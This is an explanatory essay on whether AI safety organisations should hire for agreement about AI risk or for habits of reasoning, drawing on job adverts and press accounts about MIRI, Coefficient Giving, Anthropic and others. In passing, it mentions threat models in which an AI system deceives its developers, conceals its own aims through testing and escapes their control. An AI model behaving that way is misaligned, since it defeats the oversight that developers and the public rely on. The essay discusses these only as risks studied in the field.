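# Hiring for AI safety: agreement about AI risk or good habits of reasoning?

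## What is the difference between hiring for beliefs and hiring for dispositions?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. People do this work at nonprofits, universities, government bodies and the companies that build the most capable systems. Many entered the field because they fear a catastrophe in which an AI system, or people using one, would kill a large share of humanity or permanently take power from it. Others think this is unlikely but work on safety anyway. Because people in the field disagree widely about events that have not happened, an organisation hiring there has to decide whether a candidate's opinion about the danger should count for or against them.

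Besides selecting for skill, an employer can use three kinds of screen. An *agreement screen* selects candidates by whether they hold particular conclusions about AI risk. A *disposition screen* selects them by how they form, state and revise beliefs, whatever those beliefs are. A *commitment screen* selects them by their willingness to put the organisation's purpose before pay or other personal gain. Any step at which an employer turns people away can serve as a screen, such as a question on an application form, an interview or a trial task.

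The same question can often test for either beliefs or dispositions, depending on how the interviewer marks the answer. Suppose an interviewer asks how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe this century. Comparing the candidate's number with a minimum screens for agreement, while ignoring the number and marking the explanation screens for dispositions.

### What "mission alignment" can mean

Employers seldom name any of these three screens in their job adverts. They ask for "mission alignment", or people who share the mission, and the phrase can refer to any of them.

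The clearest example of hiring for beliefs is *Technical Governance Researcher*, a job advert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works to reduce existential risk from smarter-than-human AI. MIRI looks for people "broadly aligned with MIRI's values and willing to work toward MIRI's goals". Its stated goal is for the world to build an "Off Switch" for AI, roughly a way to halt dangerous development. Even this wording leaves some room for disagreement, since a person can work toward a goal while doubting the argument for it, just as a civil servant can carry out a policy they voted against.

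METR, a nonprofit that measures the capabilities and risks of AI systems, also calls itself "mission-driven", but the surrounding text in its *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* focuses on truth-seeking, integrity and honesty about results that "may go against the grain". That mission is to find out how dangerous AI is, so someone with almost any estimate of the danger could share it.

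A press report best illustrates the commitment sense. According to unnamed people quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the culture interview at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes a question about putting the mission ahead of the future share price. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. The question is a poor guide to what applicants believe about AI risk, because someone sure that AI will be catastrophic might dread losing the money, while someone who thinks catastrophe is remote might not mind. Another applicant wrote on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, that they had honestly answered that they would not be happy, and that the interviewer did not seem to like it. An interviewer screening for dispositions might have given that applicant credit for candour.

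Most wording is more mixed than this. In BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, a company that runs introductory courses on AI safety summarises its talks with hiring managers. They wanted people who could explain from their own perspective why the work matters, who had ideally made career choices to match, and whose motivation went beyond pay. Giving reasons of one's own is a matter of disposition, the career choices are evidence of commitment, and nobody can explain why the work matters without agreeing, at least a little, that it does. (BlueDot recommends its own course on the same page as a signal of motivation, so it has a stake in how employers judge motivation.)

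OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, combines the senses in one bullet point of an advert for a researcher on misalignment, the problem of AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The ideal applicant thinks about these problems "night and day", shares the company's mission to build safe and beneficial AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work), and aligns with the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles. A candidate who thinks nobody should build AGI yet would fit MIRI's advert more easily than OpenAI's, although both are for work on preventing catastrophe.

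Knowing the field is different from agreeing with it, though the two are easy to confuse. A person can know the standard arguments thoroughly and reject them, or accept them on a friend's word without being able to state one. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that supports AI safety work, lists familiarity with the field's core concepts as ideal but not required for one role, while it expects all staff to put the mission first and to model values that include openness and calibration.

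### The beliefs an employer can ask for

An employer who does want agreement still has to say with what. There are at least five candidates:

- That advanced AI *could* be catastrophic. This is the weakest belief on the list: someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% both hold it.
- A probability of catastrophe, for example 10% or more.
- A date for the arrival of advanced AI, for example that systems able to do most human work will exist before 2035.
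- A particular threat model, meaning a specific account of how AI could cause serious harm. In one, a system deceives its developers and escapes their control. In another, a small group uses AI to design a pathogen.
- A favoured policy, such as an international halt, a licensing regime, or a lead for the most careful developer.

A candidate can hold one of these beliefs without most of the others. For example, suppose a catastrophe by 2050 requires advanced AI by 2050. Its probability is then the chance that such AI arrives in time multiplied by the chance that it proves catastrophic once it has arrived. One candidate puts arrival at 40% and the danger after arrival at 25%, while another puts them at 80% and 12.5%. Both report a 10% chance of catastrophe, but they disagree by a factor of two on each estimate behind it. They may also mean different events, if one is thinking of human extinction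 and the other of a disaster that kills a million people. So an employer who sets a minimum probability has to specify the event and the period before comparing anyone's figure with it.

Two people who both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30% may still disagree about policy. One may want a worldwide halt to AI development, and the other may want a cautious company to build the technology first so that a reckless one does not.

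Some employers describe an attitude toward the subject without giving probabilities. Forethought, a research nonprofit, writes on its *Careers* page that it "takes seriously the idea" that AI might soon drive extremely rapid technological and social change. An applicant could take that idea seriously whether they thought such change was 5% or 95% likely.

### Three dispositions, and what would show them

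*Calibration* is the match between how confident people say they are and how often they are right. About 80% of the claims that a well-calibrated person holds at 80% confidence prove true. The direct evidence of calibration is a record of forecasts, such as fifty made at 80%, of which about forty came right. Reciting percentages is not evidence, since anybody can do it. Calibration is also different from knowledge. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster can say "30%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated without knowing which days will be wet.

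Coefficient Giving's *Operating Values* uses "calibration" in a wider sense. It includes giving an honest picture of what one believes, how confidently, for what reasons, and why someone might reasonably disagree, as well as judging one's own strengths accurately. An interviewer can observe much of this in an hour, including whether a candidate is less sure where they know less, separates what they have checked from what they have heard, and can put the other side's case. These habits are related to calibration in the strict sense, but a person could have all of them and still be wrong far more than 20% of the time when they say they are 80% sure.

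*Updating* means changing one's confidence in a claim in proportion to new evidence, and people are open to updating if they are ready to do this when the evidence goes against their own view. Candidates show this openness by naming in advance an observation that would change their confidence, or by describing a past change of mind and what caused it. They also show it by keeping their view when an interviewer insists they are wrong but gives no reason.

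Bayes' rule, the theorem for how evidence should change a belief, gives "in proportion" an exact meaning. A person should multiply their odds that a claim is true by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose researchers find something ten times likelier if the world is headed for catastrophe than if it is not. A person who put the chance of catastrophe at 2% starts with odds of 2 to 98, which become 20 to 98, or about 17%. For a person who started at 30%, odds of 30 to 70 become 300 to 70, or about 81%. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 28 percentage points to about 64. An interviewer who expects open-minded people to converge when they see the same evidence would misjudge one of them.

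*Seriousness about safety* is the hardest of these dispositions to define. It can be defined as treating a possible harm as a reason to learn more and act carefully, even when one thinks the harm is unlikely. An aircraft mechanic who expects no crash but still refuses to skip a check is serious in this sense. A comparable AI safety candidate would have read the strongest case for the dangers they doubt, be able to state it in terms its defenders would accept, and have delayed or changed a piece of work because of a hazard that colleagues dismissed. Seriousness requires some belief that harm is possible, because a person who puts the chance at zero has no reason to be careful. It therefore overlaps with the belief that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but it doesn't require assigning catastrophe a high probability.

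It also differs from commitment. The mechanic may be willing to leave for an airline that pays more. People can also commit without agreeing. Coefficient Giving wants staff who cannot resolve a disagreement to "disagree and commit", which means voicing the concern openly and then putting full effort behind the decision.

### Three candidates

Three hypothetical candidates with equal skills apply for the same research job. The interviewer asks each of them how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe this century.

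Candidate A says 30%. When asked why, A names several prominent researchers who give similar figures, but cannot explain their reasons or why one should trust them over researchers who give lower figures.

Candidate B says 2%. B expects deceptive behaviour to appear first in systems too weak to do much damage, which would give developers time to correct it. Asked what would raise the estimate, B says it would go up to about 15% if a highly capable system developed a lasting aim of its own and concealed it through several rounds of testing.

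Candidate C says 30%, and reasons as well as B. C doubts that developers will learn enough about strong systems from faults in weak ones, explains step by step how that doubt leads to 30%, and says which results would lower the estimate.

An employer who requires a probability of at least 10% accepts A and C and rejects B. If the employer requires only the belief that AI could be catastrophic, all three pass, because even a 2% chance means that it could. Requiring a threat model gives an odder result. B can clearly explain the one in which a system deceives its developers but thinks it improbable, while A might agree with it without being able to describe it.

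An employer who screens for dispositions accepts B and C and rejects A, though relying on other people's judgment is not a fault in itself. Coefficient Giving lists deferring to others "when warranted" among the habits of a calibrated person, especially when others can see something that person cannot. A's reliance on these researchers would be reasonable if A could explain why they are better placed to judge than their critics and what would make A stop relying on them, but A can explain neither.

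The candidates' probabilities and reasoning don't show what they would give up, so neither determines who passes the commitment screen. Suppose A and B have each turned down a better-paid job to work on safety, and C says frankly that they would leave for a doubled salary elsewhere. On this screen, the employer admits A and B and rejects C.

| Screen | A: 30%, cites others | B: 2%, gives reasons | C: 30%, gives reasons |
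|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement that AI could be catastrophic | admitted | admitted | admitted |
| Agreement on a chance of at least 10% | admitted | rejected | admitted |
| Disposition | rejected | admitted | admitted |
| Commitment | admitted | admitted | rejected |

An employer who wants both the 10% estimate and good reasoning hires C. If the employer also screens for commitment, nobody qualifies. No combination of these screens can determine who is right about AI. If the danger is large, B's estimate is badly wrong despite careful reasoning, and A's is closer to the truth, though A doesn't know why.

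### Reliability and validity

Whichever quality an employer prefers, the hiring screen has to detect it, and psychologists judge a measure by its reliability and validity. *Reliability* is how consistently it gives the same result for the same person on different occasions or with different raters. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms and then 75 a minute later is unreliable. *Validity* is how well it measures what it claims to measure, or predicts what its user wants to predict. The written theory test for drivers gives the same mark whoever grades it, but that mark poorly predicts whether someone can reverse into a parking space.

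As the driving test shows, a measure can be reliable without being valid for the purpose at hand. Poor reliability also limits validity, because a scale whose readings vary by five kilograms cannot track a loss of two. Two interviewers who ask A for a probability will both write down 30%, so an employer can record stated agreement quite consistently, but that consistency is not evidence that people who say 30% do better safety work than people who say 2%. With a disposition screen, reliability is already a problem, since one interviewer may find B's explanation careful and another may find it glib.

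Commitment questions can go wrong in the same way when interviewers vary them. A former Anthropic employee told Axios that interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a full script, which could explain why some applicants remembered a question about a stock crash and others one about a general trade-off between safety and revenue. Two applicants who seem to differ in commitment may have answered different questions.

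## What do AI safety organisations say they look for?

Organisations that work on AI safety publish a good deal about the people they want to hire, including in job adverts. Reporters can find out more about interviews, but their sources often insist on anonymity. Candidates know what they were asked but seldom learn what the interviewer thought of their answers. The clearest contrast in the organisations' own statements is between those of MIRI and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

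### MIRI asks for agreement on a policy

In *Manager (Technical Governance Team)*, an undated advert that a jobs site reposted, MIRI looks for a manager who is broadly aligned with its values and wants to work toward its goals, "i.e., the world needs to build an Off Switch for AI". The manager should also support the research directions of the team, which works on how governments could restrain AI development. In its advert for a researcher on the same team, MIRI asked only for someone "willing" to work toward the goals. The manager's duties, which include reviewing the team's papers before publication for consistency with MIRI's broader goals, may explain the stronger requirement. A manager who thought the Off Switch was a mistake would have to enforce a view they rejected.

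MIRI is screening for agreement with a policy here, rather than with an estimate of risk, and someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% may still want an Off Switch. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, might struggle to meet the requirement even though he worries about many of the same dangers. Fore (2026), in the Fortune article *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, reports that Amodei has repeatedly warned that AI could serve bioterrorists or operate beyond human control. But in November 2026 he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", adding that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that safe AI was possible.

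Later in the same advert, MIRI says it would also like people who point out flaws in their own and other people's thinking, say when they are confused, and know when to defer to someone else's decision. These habits are close to what a disposition screen looks for. But MIRI presents them as areas in which a candidate may be "particularly strong", whereas it mentions alignment with its goals in its first sentence about whom it wants. It does not describe how interviewers would assess these habits or alignment with its goals.

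MIRI does describe a method for one route into the organisation. Brewer and Barnett (2025), in *Announcing*, invited applications to an eight-week research fellowship with MIRI's governance team, and named finding full-time staff as one of the fellowship's main goals. Applicants fill in a form that should take 45 to 60 minutes. Fellows receive $1,200 a week, spend the first week choosing or designing a project, and work on it for the other seven under the team's guidance. At 40 hours a week, the team has about 320 hours of each fellow's work to judge.

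The stated criterion, that strong applicants "care deeply about existential risk", is less strict than the manager's. On its face, it tests whether applicants take safety seriously, which is a disposition. But three of the eight example projects that Brewer and Barnett list explicitly concern halting AI development, including one on how governments could monitor chip production during a halt, and most of the others concern international agreements or ways of verifying limits on AI. In practice this narrows the field, because few people who thought a halt absurd would volunteer to spend two months on such projects.

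At least one of the projects would also show a supervisor how a fellow handles unwelcome evidence. The fellow would test the common assumption that current AI chips are too insecure for inspectors to rely on when checking compliance with an international agreement remotely. If the assumption is wrong, governments could verify an agreement without waiting years for new chips, so evidence that the assumption is right would be bad news for the team.

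In late 2025, MIRI posted a call for communications staff on the forum LessWrong. At least in its abridged form, the call doesn't require applicants to hold any particular beliefs. MIRI wants the team to get "the MIRI worldview" in front of as many people as possible, and it imagines a meeting at which one member reports on the metaphor that best clears up an item on MIRI's list of "Key Confusions". The work makes a requirement about beliefs almost unnecessary, because an applicant who thought the public was right about several of those items would find the job hard.

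MIRI was also recruiting at that stage mostly among people it already knew. It was "highly interested in hearing from people in our existing network", asked readers to tell friends with relevant skills, and planned a wider push on LinkedIn from January. A network formed around an organisation's ideas probably has a higher share of people who accept them than the labour market does. Recruiting from it first therefore partly screens for agreement, even if nobody intends it and no interviewer asks about beliefs.

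### Coefficient Giving asks for openness and some conviction

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, published an undated list of the four qualities it valued most in employees in every role: ownership, openness, calibration and inclusiveness. In *Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Strategic Communications*, a job advert with a deadline in January 2026, it expects all staff to model the same four.

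Open Philanthropy wants staff to be open to the possibility that its basic assumptions about philanthropy, philosophy or "how the world works" are mistaken. They should accept evidence of failure even when suppressing it would make their work or their worldview look better, and should judge unfamiliar arguments on their merits, even when the implications are strange. It also wants them to be well calibrated, and encourages them to express uncertainty in numbers and to give a study little weight until they understand how the researchers did it. Someone could meet all these standards whether they doubt that AI is very dangerous or think the danger is enormous.

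As part of ownership, the organisation expects employees to ask questions about an assignment until they "actively believe in" it, instead of doing it because a manager told them to. This belief concerns a piece of work, such as a grant the employee is investigating, and nobody has to hold it when they join. An employee who remains unconvinced can argue that the project is ill-conceived and should not go ahead. If the manager still wants it done, the two should openly agree to disagree.

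Read this way, the demand is mostly about disposition, since an employee can meet it by questioning assignments and admitting doubts. It still requires some agreement, because someone who had to agree to disagree about every assignment would be following the rules but would be in the wrong job.

Coefficient Giving can tolerate more doubt about AI risk than MIRI can, because its mission is broader. It aims to help others as much as it can with its resources, and although its AI fund is its largest, it also runs funds for global health, farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness. An employee who came to think AI risk was overrated could argue for moving money to one of these without rejecting the mission. An employee who came to think the same at MIRI would have little reason to stay, because MIRI exists to reduce the risks from smarter-than-human AI. The difference is smaller on Coefficient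 Giving's AI governance team, whose purpose is to fund work that reduces catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

The program officer in the January advert would join that team and fund public communication about AI. Even so, the organisation again treats familiarity with the subject as desirable but optional, and accepts a record of learning new policy areas quickly in its place. It also asks for the ability to understand, evaluate and synthesise competing perspectives.

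Coefficient Giving moved closer to screening for agreement when it advertised a job on its own communications team that same month, in a notice reposted by the jobs site Mediabistro. Above all, it wanted somebody motivated by its mission. It said people in its communications roles are most satisfied when "genuinely bought into" its aims. Applicants did not need to agree with every aspect of its work, but they should be excited about helping to reduce risks from advanced AI. The job therefore requires some belief that advanced AI is dangerous, though a candidate who puts the danger at 2% could meet that requirement.

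The organisation does not explain, in either advert or in its list of values, how an interviewer should test for openness or calibration. The only details it gives about its selection method are that it may use AI in a first sift of applications and that a human reviews every one. Open Philanthropy does warn staff against rewarding someone for talking a lot in a meeting when the talk reveals little about the quality of their ideas. An interviewer listening for careful reasoning could make the same mistake with a fluent candidate.

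### Anthropic's culture interview

Anthropic gives every candidate a culture interview as well as technical or other job-specific tests. The company has published little about what the interview covers, so most of the detail comes from reporters and applicants.

Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, lists seven principles. "Put the mission first" makes the mission the final arbiter of decisions, which amounts to a commitment criterion. "Hold light and shade" concerns belief. Under that principle, staff should keep in mind that AI could pose unprecedented risks and bring unprecedented benefits. This excludes only people who are certain that AI is harmless and people who see no good in it.

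Anthropic's careers page also says that interviewers generally ask technical applicants about their experience and what motivates them. For other roles, the company wants clarity, judgment and "a genuine interest in the mission", and interviewers try to understand how applicants think through problems and what draws them to the work. How applicants think through problems reflects their disposition, while asking what draws them to Anthropic could reveal their beliefs, their commitment or both.

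Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and president, described the purpose of the culture interview in a video from about 2024, transcribed in Bain Capital Ventures' *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei on How To Maintain Your Startup’s Culture in Hypergrowth*. She recommended that founders write their values down early, with examples of what each looks like in practice, and then assess candidates for them as objectively as possible. She considers a value well written if people can leave a room knowing what they will do differently because of it. Without this, she warned, hiring runs on "vibes" and interviewers favour candidates who seem similar to themselves.

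She added that Anthropic had held a culture interview "since day one", and that it helped the company learn how candidates would work with others there. None of this requires a particular opinion about AI risk. In text accompanying the video, the investment firm Bain Capital Ventures writes that Anthropic wants its team on the same page while allowing for disagreement and for views to evolve. This is the investor's paraphrase, and it does not specify how much a candidate can disagree in the interview itself.

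The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews* summarises a May 2026 Bloomberg Businessweek feature, which reported that candidates face up to five rounds of interviews and tests. In the culture round, they answer questions about their values, their worldview and ethical dilemmas, and Anthropic expects them to think critically about the company itself. Asking candidates to criticise the company screens for a disposition if interviewers give credit for criticisms they disagree with. Questions about worldview could screen for beliefs or dispositions, depending on how interviewers mark the answers, and applicants cannot tell which.

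The Decoder adds that a candidate who fails this interview has almost no chance of being hired. If one interviewer misjudges a candidate, strong results in the technical rounds are unlikely to make up for it.

The Information's *The Cult of Anthropic* calls the interview behavioural, and reports that people who had been through the process found it weightier and more focused on ethics than similar interviews at other firms. One engineer told the publication that Anthropic's recruiters also contact many candidates' former colleagues and friends to ask about their character. A friend might describe what a candidate did when honesty had a downside, which is harder to trust coming from the candidate, though friends are also likely to be kind. Character is broader than what any of the three screens covers. Depending on what the recruiter asks, a reference could provide evidence of commitment (whether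 the candidate ever gave up money for a principle) or of disposition (whether the candidate admits mistakes).

Axios gives the most specific account of the questions, based on applicants and people familiar with the process. Besides asking how candidates would feel if the share price went to zero, interviewers ask them to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. The quandary question is about disposition, because the answer can show how someone reasons when considerations conflict. The answer is also evidence of commitment if the choice meant giving something up. The company nominates employees to conduct the interviews.

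Accounts differ on how long Anthropic has asked the share-price question. Two former employees told Axios that it was not previously part of the interview, but posts on the anonymous site Blind indicate that candidates were already being asked it in 2025. These accounts could all be true if the interview is as old as the company, as Daniela Amodei's statement implies, and the question was added later, perhaps after the two had left. Interviewers also vary the questions, so two employees from the same period might have known different versions. Axios reports no comment from Anthropic on when or why the question was added.

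One possible reason is that joining Anthropic has become far more lucrative. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and Fore reports that the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the initial price. Of its 5,300 staff, an estimated 598 besides the founders became worth at least $100 million. An interviewer may now have much more to lose in the imagined crash than the applicant who is asked how they would feel about it.

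Anthropic does not negotiate pay, so applicants have few other chances to show how they weigh money against the mission. One is the written application. Fortune (2025) reported in May that applicants had to answer an open question, "Why Anthropic?", in 200 to 400 words without help from AI. Anthropic said it banned AI help so that it could evaluate applicants' own communication skills. The answer can include beliefs about risk, reasons for holding them and personal motives, and Anthropic did not tell applicants how it weighed these.

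Dario Amodei writes that many candidates joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. He says that once they have accepted an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason, in the hope that those companies will copy it. His account supports the idea that conduct on safety attracts people to the company, but he has more interest than anyone in that being true, and new hires would be unlikely to tell their chief executive that they joined for the shares.

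### Forethought and the wider pool of hiring managers

Forethought, a research nonprofit that takes seriously the idea of very rapid AI-driven change, wants researchers who have opinions, but it doesn't prescribe most of them. Forethought's *(Senior) Research Fellow* describes a good senior candidate as someone who cares about important questions in navigating rapid AI progress, has their own views on which matter most, and has ideas for research directions. Less senior fellows may still be developing a direction and would work with other researchers. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely but expects AI to transform the economy within a decade might do well, while a candidate who could only repeat what prominent researchers believe would do badly, even if they thought the risk was high.

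Someone who thinks rapid change itself is improbable is a harder case. Forethought says on its careers page that its purpose is to help prepare for an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. A sceptic could still take the job, reasoning that work on an unlikely event is worthwhile if the event would matter enough and few people are preparing for it. That applicant would agree that the question deserves work but disagree with the forecast.

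BlueDot spoke to more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications, and found that they struggled most to find people who can lead work independently and who "care deeply about AI risk". BlueDot's summary does not distinguish caring about the risk from believing that it is high, and a manager who hears a candidate put the risk at 2% may doubt that they care deeply. METR's advert avoids this ambiguity by describing how staff should treat evidence, with an emphasis on truth-seeking and honesty about awkward results.

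The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 leaders of organisations that work on making advanced AI go well. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* reports that several said a BlueDot course or a fellowship can give enough AI context to people who are talented or have one to three years of relevant experience, except in technical AI research. People can take a course without accepting its conclusions, though anyone who chooses to spend weeks on the subject has probably already decided that it matters. Managers who consider this enough background are unlikely to expect a settled view on every threat model. Both surveys record what employers say they want, not whom they hired.

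### The stated criteria compared

The table lists each organisation's main criteria and the type of source for each. "Mixed" means interviewers could use the same material for more than one kind of screen.

| Organisation and date | Source | Stated criterion | Kind of screen | Stated method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, manager, undated | Own words, reposted | Aligned with its values; wants to work toward its goals, including an Off Switch | Agreement on policy | None described |
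| MIRI, fellowship, December 2025 | Own words | Cares deeply about existential risk; works autonomously | Disposition (seriousness) | Application form, then eight weeks of project work |
| Coefficient Giving, values, undated | Own words, under its old name | Ownership, openness, calibration, inclusiveness | Mostly disposition; some agreement and commitment | None described |
| Coefficient Giving, communications, January 2026 | Own words, reposted | Bought into its aims, though not every aspect of its work | Partial agreement; commitment | Application, with human review |
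| Anthropic, careers page, 2026 | Own words | Puts the mission first; sees risks and benefits | Commitment; weak agreement | Questions about motives and reasoning |
| Anthropic, culture interview, May 2026 | Press | Values, worldview, ethical dilemmas, critical view of the company | Mixed | Interview, close to a veto |
| Anthropic, share-price question, August 2026 | Press and candidates' accounts | Puts the mission before the share price | Commitment | Suggested question in the culture interview |
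| Anthropic, references, undated | Candidate's account, through the press | Good character | Mixed | Calls to former colleagues and friends |
| Forethought, senior fellow, undated | Own words | Cares about questions on rapid AI progress; has own views | Disposition; agreement that the questions matter | None described |
| More than ten employers, undated | BlueDot's interviews | Leads work independently; cares deeply about AI risk | Mixed | None described |

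### Evidence that the methods work

To show that a screen works, an employer would need to compare candidates' results on it with their later performance in the job. No such comparison appears in Anthropic's careers page, Daniela Amodei's interview, MIRI's manager advert and fellowship announcement, Open Philanthropy's list of values or Coefficient Giving's two adverts. Employers may have the figures but keep them private, since hiring records are sensitive and publishing a scoring method would help applicants prepare for it.

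The closest thing to a finding is Coefficient Giving's remark that people in communications roles are most satisfied when they believe in its aims. The remark is based on experience with staff, but the organisation gives no numbers, and satisfied employees don't necessarily do good work. They may stay longer, but they may also have less reason to raise the doubts that the organisation asks for as part of its value of openness.

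MIRI's fellowship is the most promising method on the list, because the team can judge finished research instead of a description of someone's habits. Brewer and Barnett announced it before it began, so their post has no results. If most fellows already favour a halt to AI development, even good results would tell the team only which fellows do good research, not whether people who oppose a halt would have done it as well.

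In a 2025 advert, Anthropic sought a recruiting leader to establish consistent interview programmes that could keep up with its growth. Consistency between interviewers would make the interviews more reliable, and following Daniela Amodei's advice to define each value with examples could also help. But greater consistency would not show that the culture interview is valid, meaning that it picks people who behave better under pressure.

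Press accounts offer some indirect evidence about whether the interview picks committed people. The engineer who spoke to The Information had heard from a recruiter that only a small percentage of applicants get through the behavioural interview unscathed. If that is right, the interview is very selective, but a high rejection rate doesn't show that it selects for commitment. The Information also describes Anthropic's employees as perhaps the most ideologically devoted at any developer of AI models, to the point that some researchers call the company "cultish". One would expect this if the interview picked committed people, but the publication suggests other causes too, including monthly talks in which Dario Amodei discusses the future of AI with staff. Those talks could produce devotion in people who joined with little of it.

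Amodei's reported doubts about newer employees suggest the opposite. If Anthropic has interviewed every candidate about culture since its founding, the people whose motives he questions all passed that interview. Either some of them gave the right answers for the wrong reasons, or he is mistaken about why they joined.

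## Why would an organisation require agreement about AI risk?

Employers who ask for agreement may care just as much about how candidates reason. They argue that two people who reason equally well can still do different work because they start from different beliefs, and that a manager will often fail to notice the difference.

### Work that managers cannot check

Suppose that B, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2%, and C, who puts it at 30%, both become research leads and choose their own projects. One project would have a 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, and preventing a catastrophe is worth 1,000 units of good. For C the project is worth 0.30 × 0.01 × 1,000, or 3 units. For B it is worth 0.2. Another project, which would make today's chatbots less likely to give bad medical advice, is worth 1 unit for certain. C chooses the first project and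 B chooses the second, and neither has made a mistake. An employer who shares C's estimate will think that B's choice wasted two units of good, even though B's year-end report will describe competent, useful work.

*Organizational alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that staff alignment with an organisation's goal matters more when that goal is to work out priorities for the long-term future, because the output is so hard to measure. Alignment also matters more for people with more power to make decisions. Besides hiring, the post's remedies include fair treatment, culture, good managers and pay based on the value someone adds. But the research lead's employer has no way to measure that value, so choosing the right person at the start matters more in this kind of work.

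The obvious objection is that B could use the employer's figure without agreeing with it. Someone who understands a view well enough can choose the project it favours, much as a chess coach can prepare a pupil to play an opening the coach would never choose.

Defenders of the agreement screen can reply that this works only for decisions that people discuss or write down. Researchers also make hundreds of small choices, mostly on instinct, such as which odd result to chase and when to drop an idea. People may also overrate their grasp of views they reject. In a comment on *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline*, a forum post on hiring, someone who once ran a small AI safety group warns against reducing other people's worldviews to a few points and believing one has understood them, and admits to having made this mistake. An employer could test for it by asking B to rank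 ten projects as C would, then comparing the result with C's own ranking. If they matched, the employer would have less reason to insist on belief, at least for choices of that size.

"Alignment" in this debate also tends to mean more than agreeing on an estimate. *Talent, value alignment, and scaling the animal movement*, a post by someone with over 20 years in training and staff development, disagrees with a proposal that animal charities be cautious about using value-aligned people for work that is easy to monitor. But it calls for particular care over misalignment in leadership and in hard-to-monitor work. It defines value alignment as sharing the movement's priorities and norms, including taking animal suffering seriously, caring about evidence and being willing to update. B would meet the equivalent standard in AI safety. A doubter in an animal charity may not care much about animals,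 whereas B wants to prevent a catastrophe as much as C does and disagrees only about its likelihood. The comparison therefore supports asking candidates about their aims. The argument for asking about their estimates has to rest on cases like the choice between the two projects, where the estimate alone decides what someone works on.

### Questions a small team wants to leave closed

A team of six designing a way to monitor chip factories during a halt to AI development cannot debate every week whether the world needs a halt. The question is fair, but the team has to assume some answer before it can design anything.

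People who make this argument don't necessarily want uniformity. A team might agree that AI far more capable than people is possible and could arrive this century, but still argue about when it will arrive, threat models and methods. It could also invite a strong sceptic for a week, which is long enough to find out where they disagree without having to run a project together.

However, a person can work from a premise without believing it. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a mathematician who doubted it could still check every step of the proofs. Similarly, someone who doubts that AI progress will be very rapid could work at Forethought on research that assumes it will be.

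People accept a stated assumption more easily than one hidden in their team's vocabulary. When colleagues discuss what "the AI" would want, they assume that future systems will be single agents with stable goals. Someone who rejects this assumption will object before the meeting reaches its topic. The team may need to hear the objection, since colleagues who share a premise can also share an error, but it still takes up meeting time.

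Saving time is a benefit, but it doesn't require belief. An employer could ask B, "Could you work for a year on the assumption that such systems are coming, and save your doubts for the quarterly review?", and B might honestly say yes.

### Speaking for the organisation

The case for agreement is stronger when the job is to persuade. A presenter on live radio might ask a spokesperson for a group campaigning to halt AI development, "Do you believe this yourself?" A spokesperson who doesn't must lie, dodge the question or undermine the campaign. MIRI, which recruits communications staff to spread its worldview, could reasonably want to avoid hiring such a person.

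Someone who hears a campaigner warn of disaster usually assumes that the campaigner is worried, and gives the warning more weight for that reason. If a journalist discovered that the campaigner privately thought the warning was nonsense, listeners would have grounds to distrust the organisation's other statements too. Barristers can argue for clients whose innocence they doubt without being called dishonest, because a court knows that a barrister speaks for a client.

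This argument only justifies asking for beliefs the person will have to express. Someone campaigning for a halt needs to want one, but does not necessarily need to share the organisation's estimate of the danger. A 2% chance that AI kills all eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths, which some people would consider reason enough to stop. B could make that case sincerely, though not if the script called catastrophe likely. The group's video editor never has to answer the presenter's question and could do excellent work while disagreeing with the whole script.

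### Promotion to posts that set strategy

Generalists, meaning people who run operations, build organisations or manage research, often start with tasks that a manager can check. A few years later they may be deciding which research to fund or when to criticise a company in public. An employer may therefore assess a candidate for programme manager as a possible future director.

The commenter who warned about oversimplifying worldviews sees two options. An organisation can hire someone and severely limit their chances of promotion, accepting the awkwardness this may cause, or it can hire someone with reasonable value alignment and the ability to understand strategy. The commenter thinks the limit might work for a specialist such as an accountant, but adds that another organisation may later hire that person for a role that suits them badly. (The commenter also admits to having relatively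 little management experience.)

An employer can, however, wait until promotion to consider a person's beliefs. By then it will have seen several years of their work and won't need to guess from an interview. Beliefs may also change in that time, so agreement at hiring doesn't guarantee agreement later. The argument for requiring agreement at hiring remains nearly as strong in very small organisations, where the programme manager may have to take over within weeks of the director leaving. Good people could also leave if they see that disagreement will limit their promotion, so an employer that intends to set such a limit should tell candidates before they accept the job.

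Employers disagree about this. The post on generalists draws on seven interviews and one written response, mostly from organisations that work on governance or on building up the field. Some participants put mission alignment first, because they think a new hire can learn about the field on the job but a lack of commitment is harder to fix. Others put professional competence first, because they think anyone willing to work in AI safety at current salaries has already shown some commitment, and that too much screening for alignment shuts out strong candidates. The interviewers note that nobody in the field has systematically tested either side's predictions.

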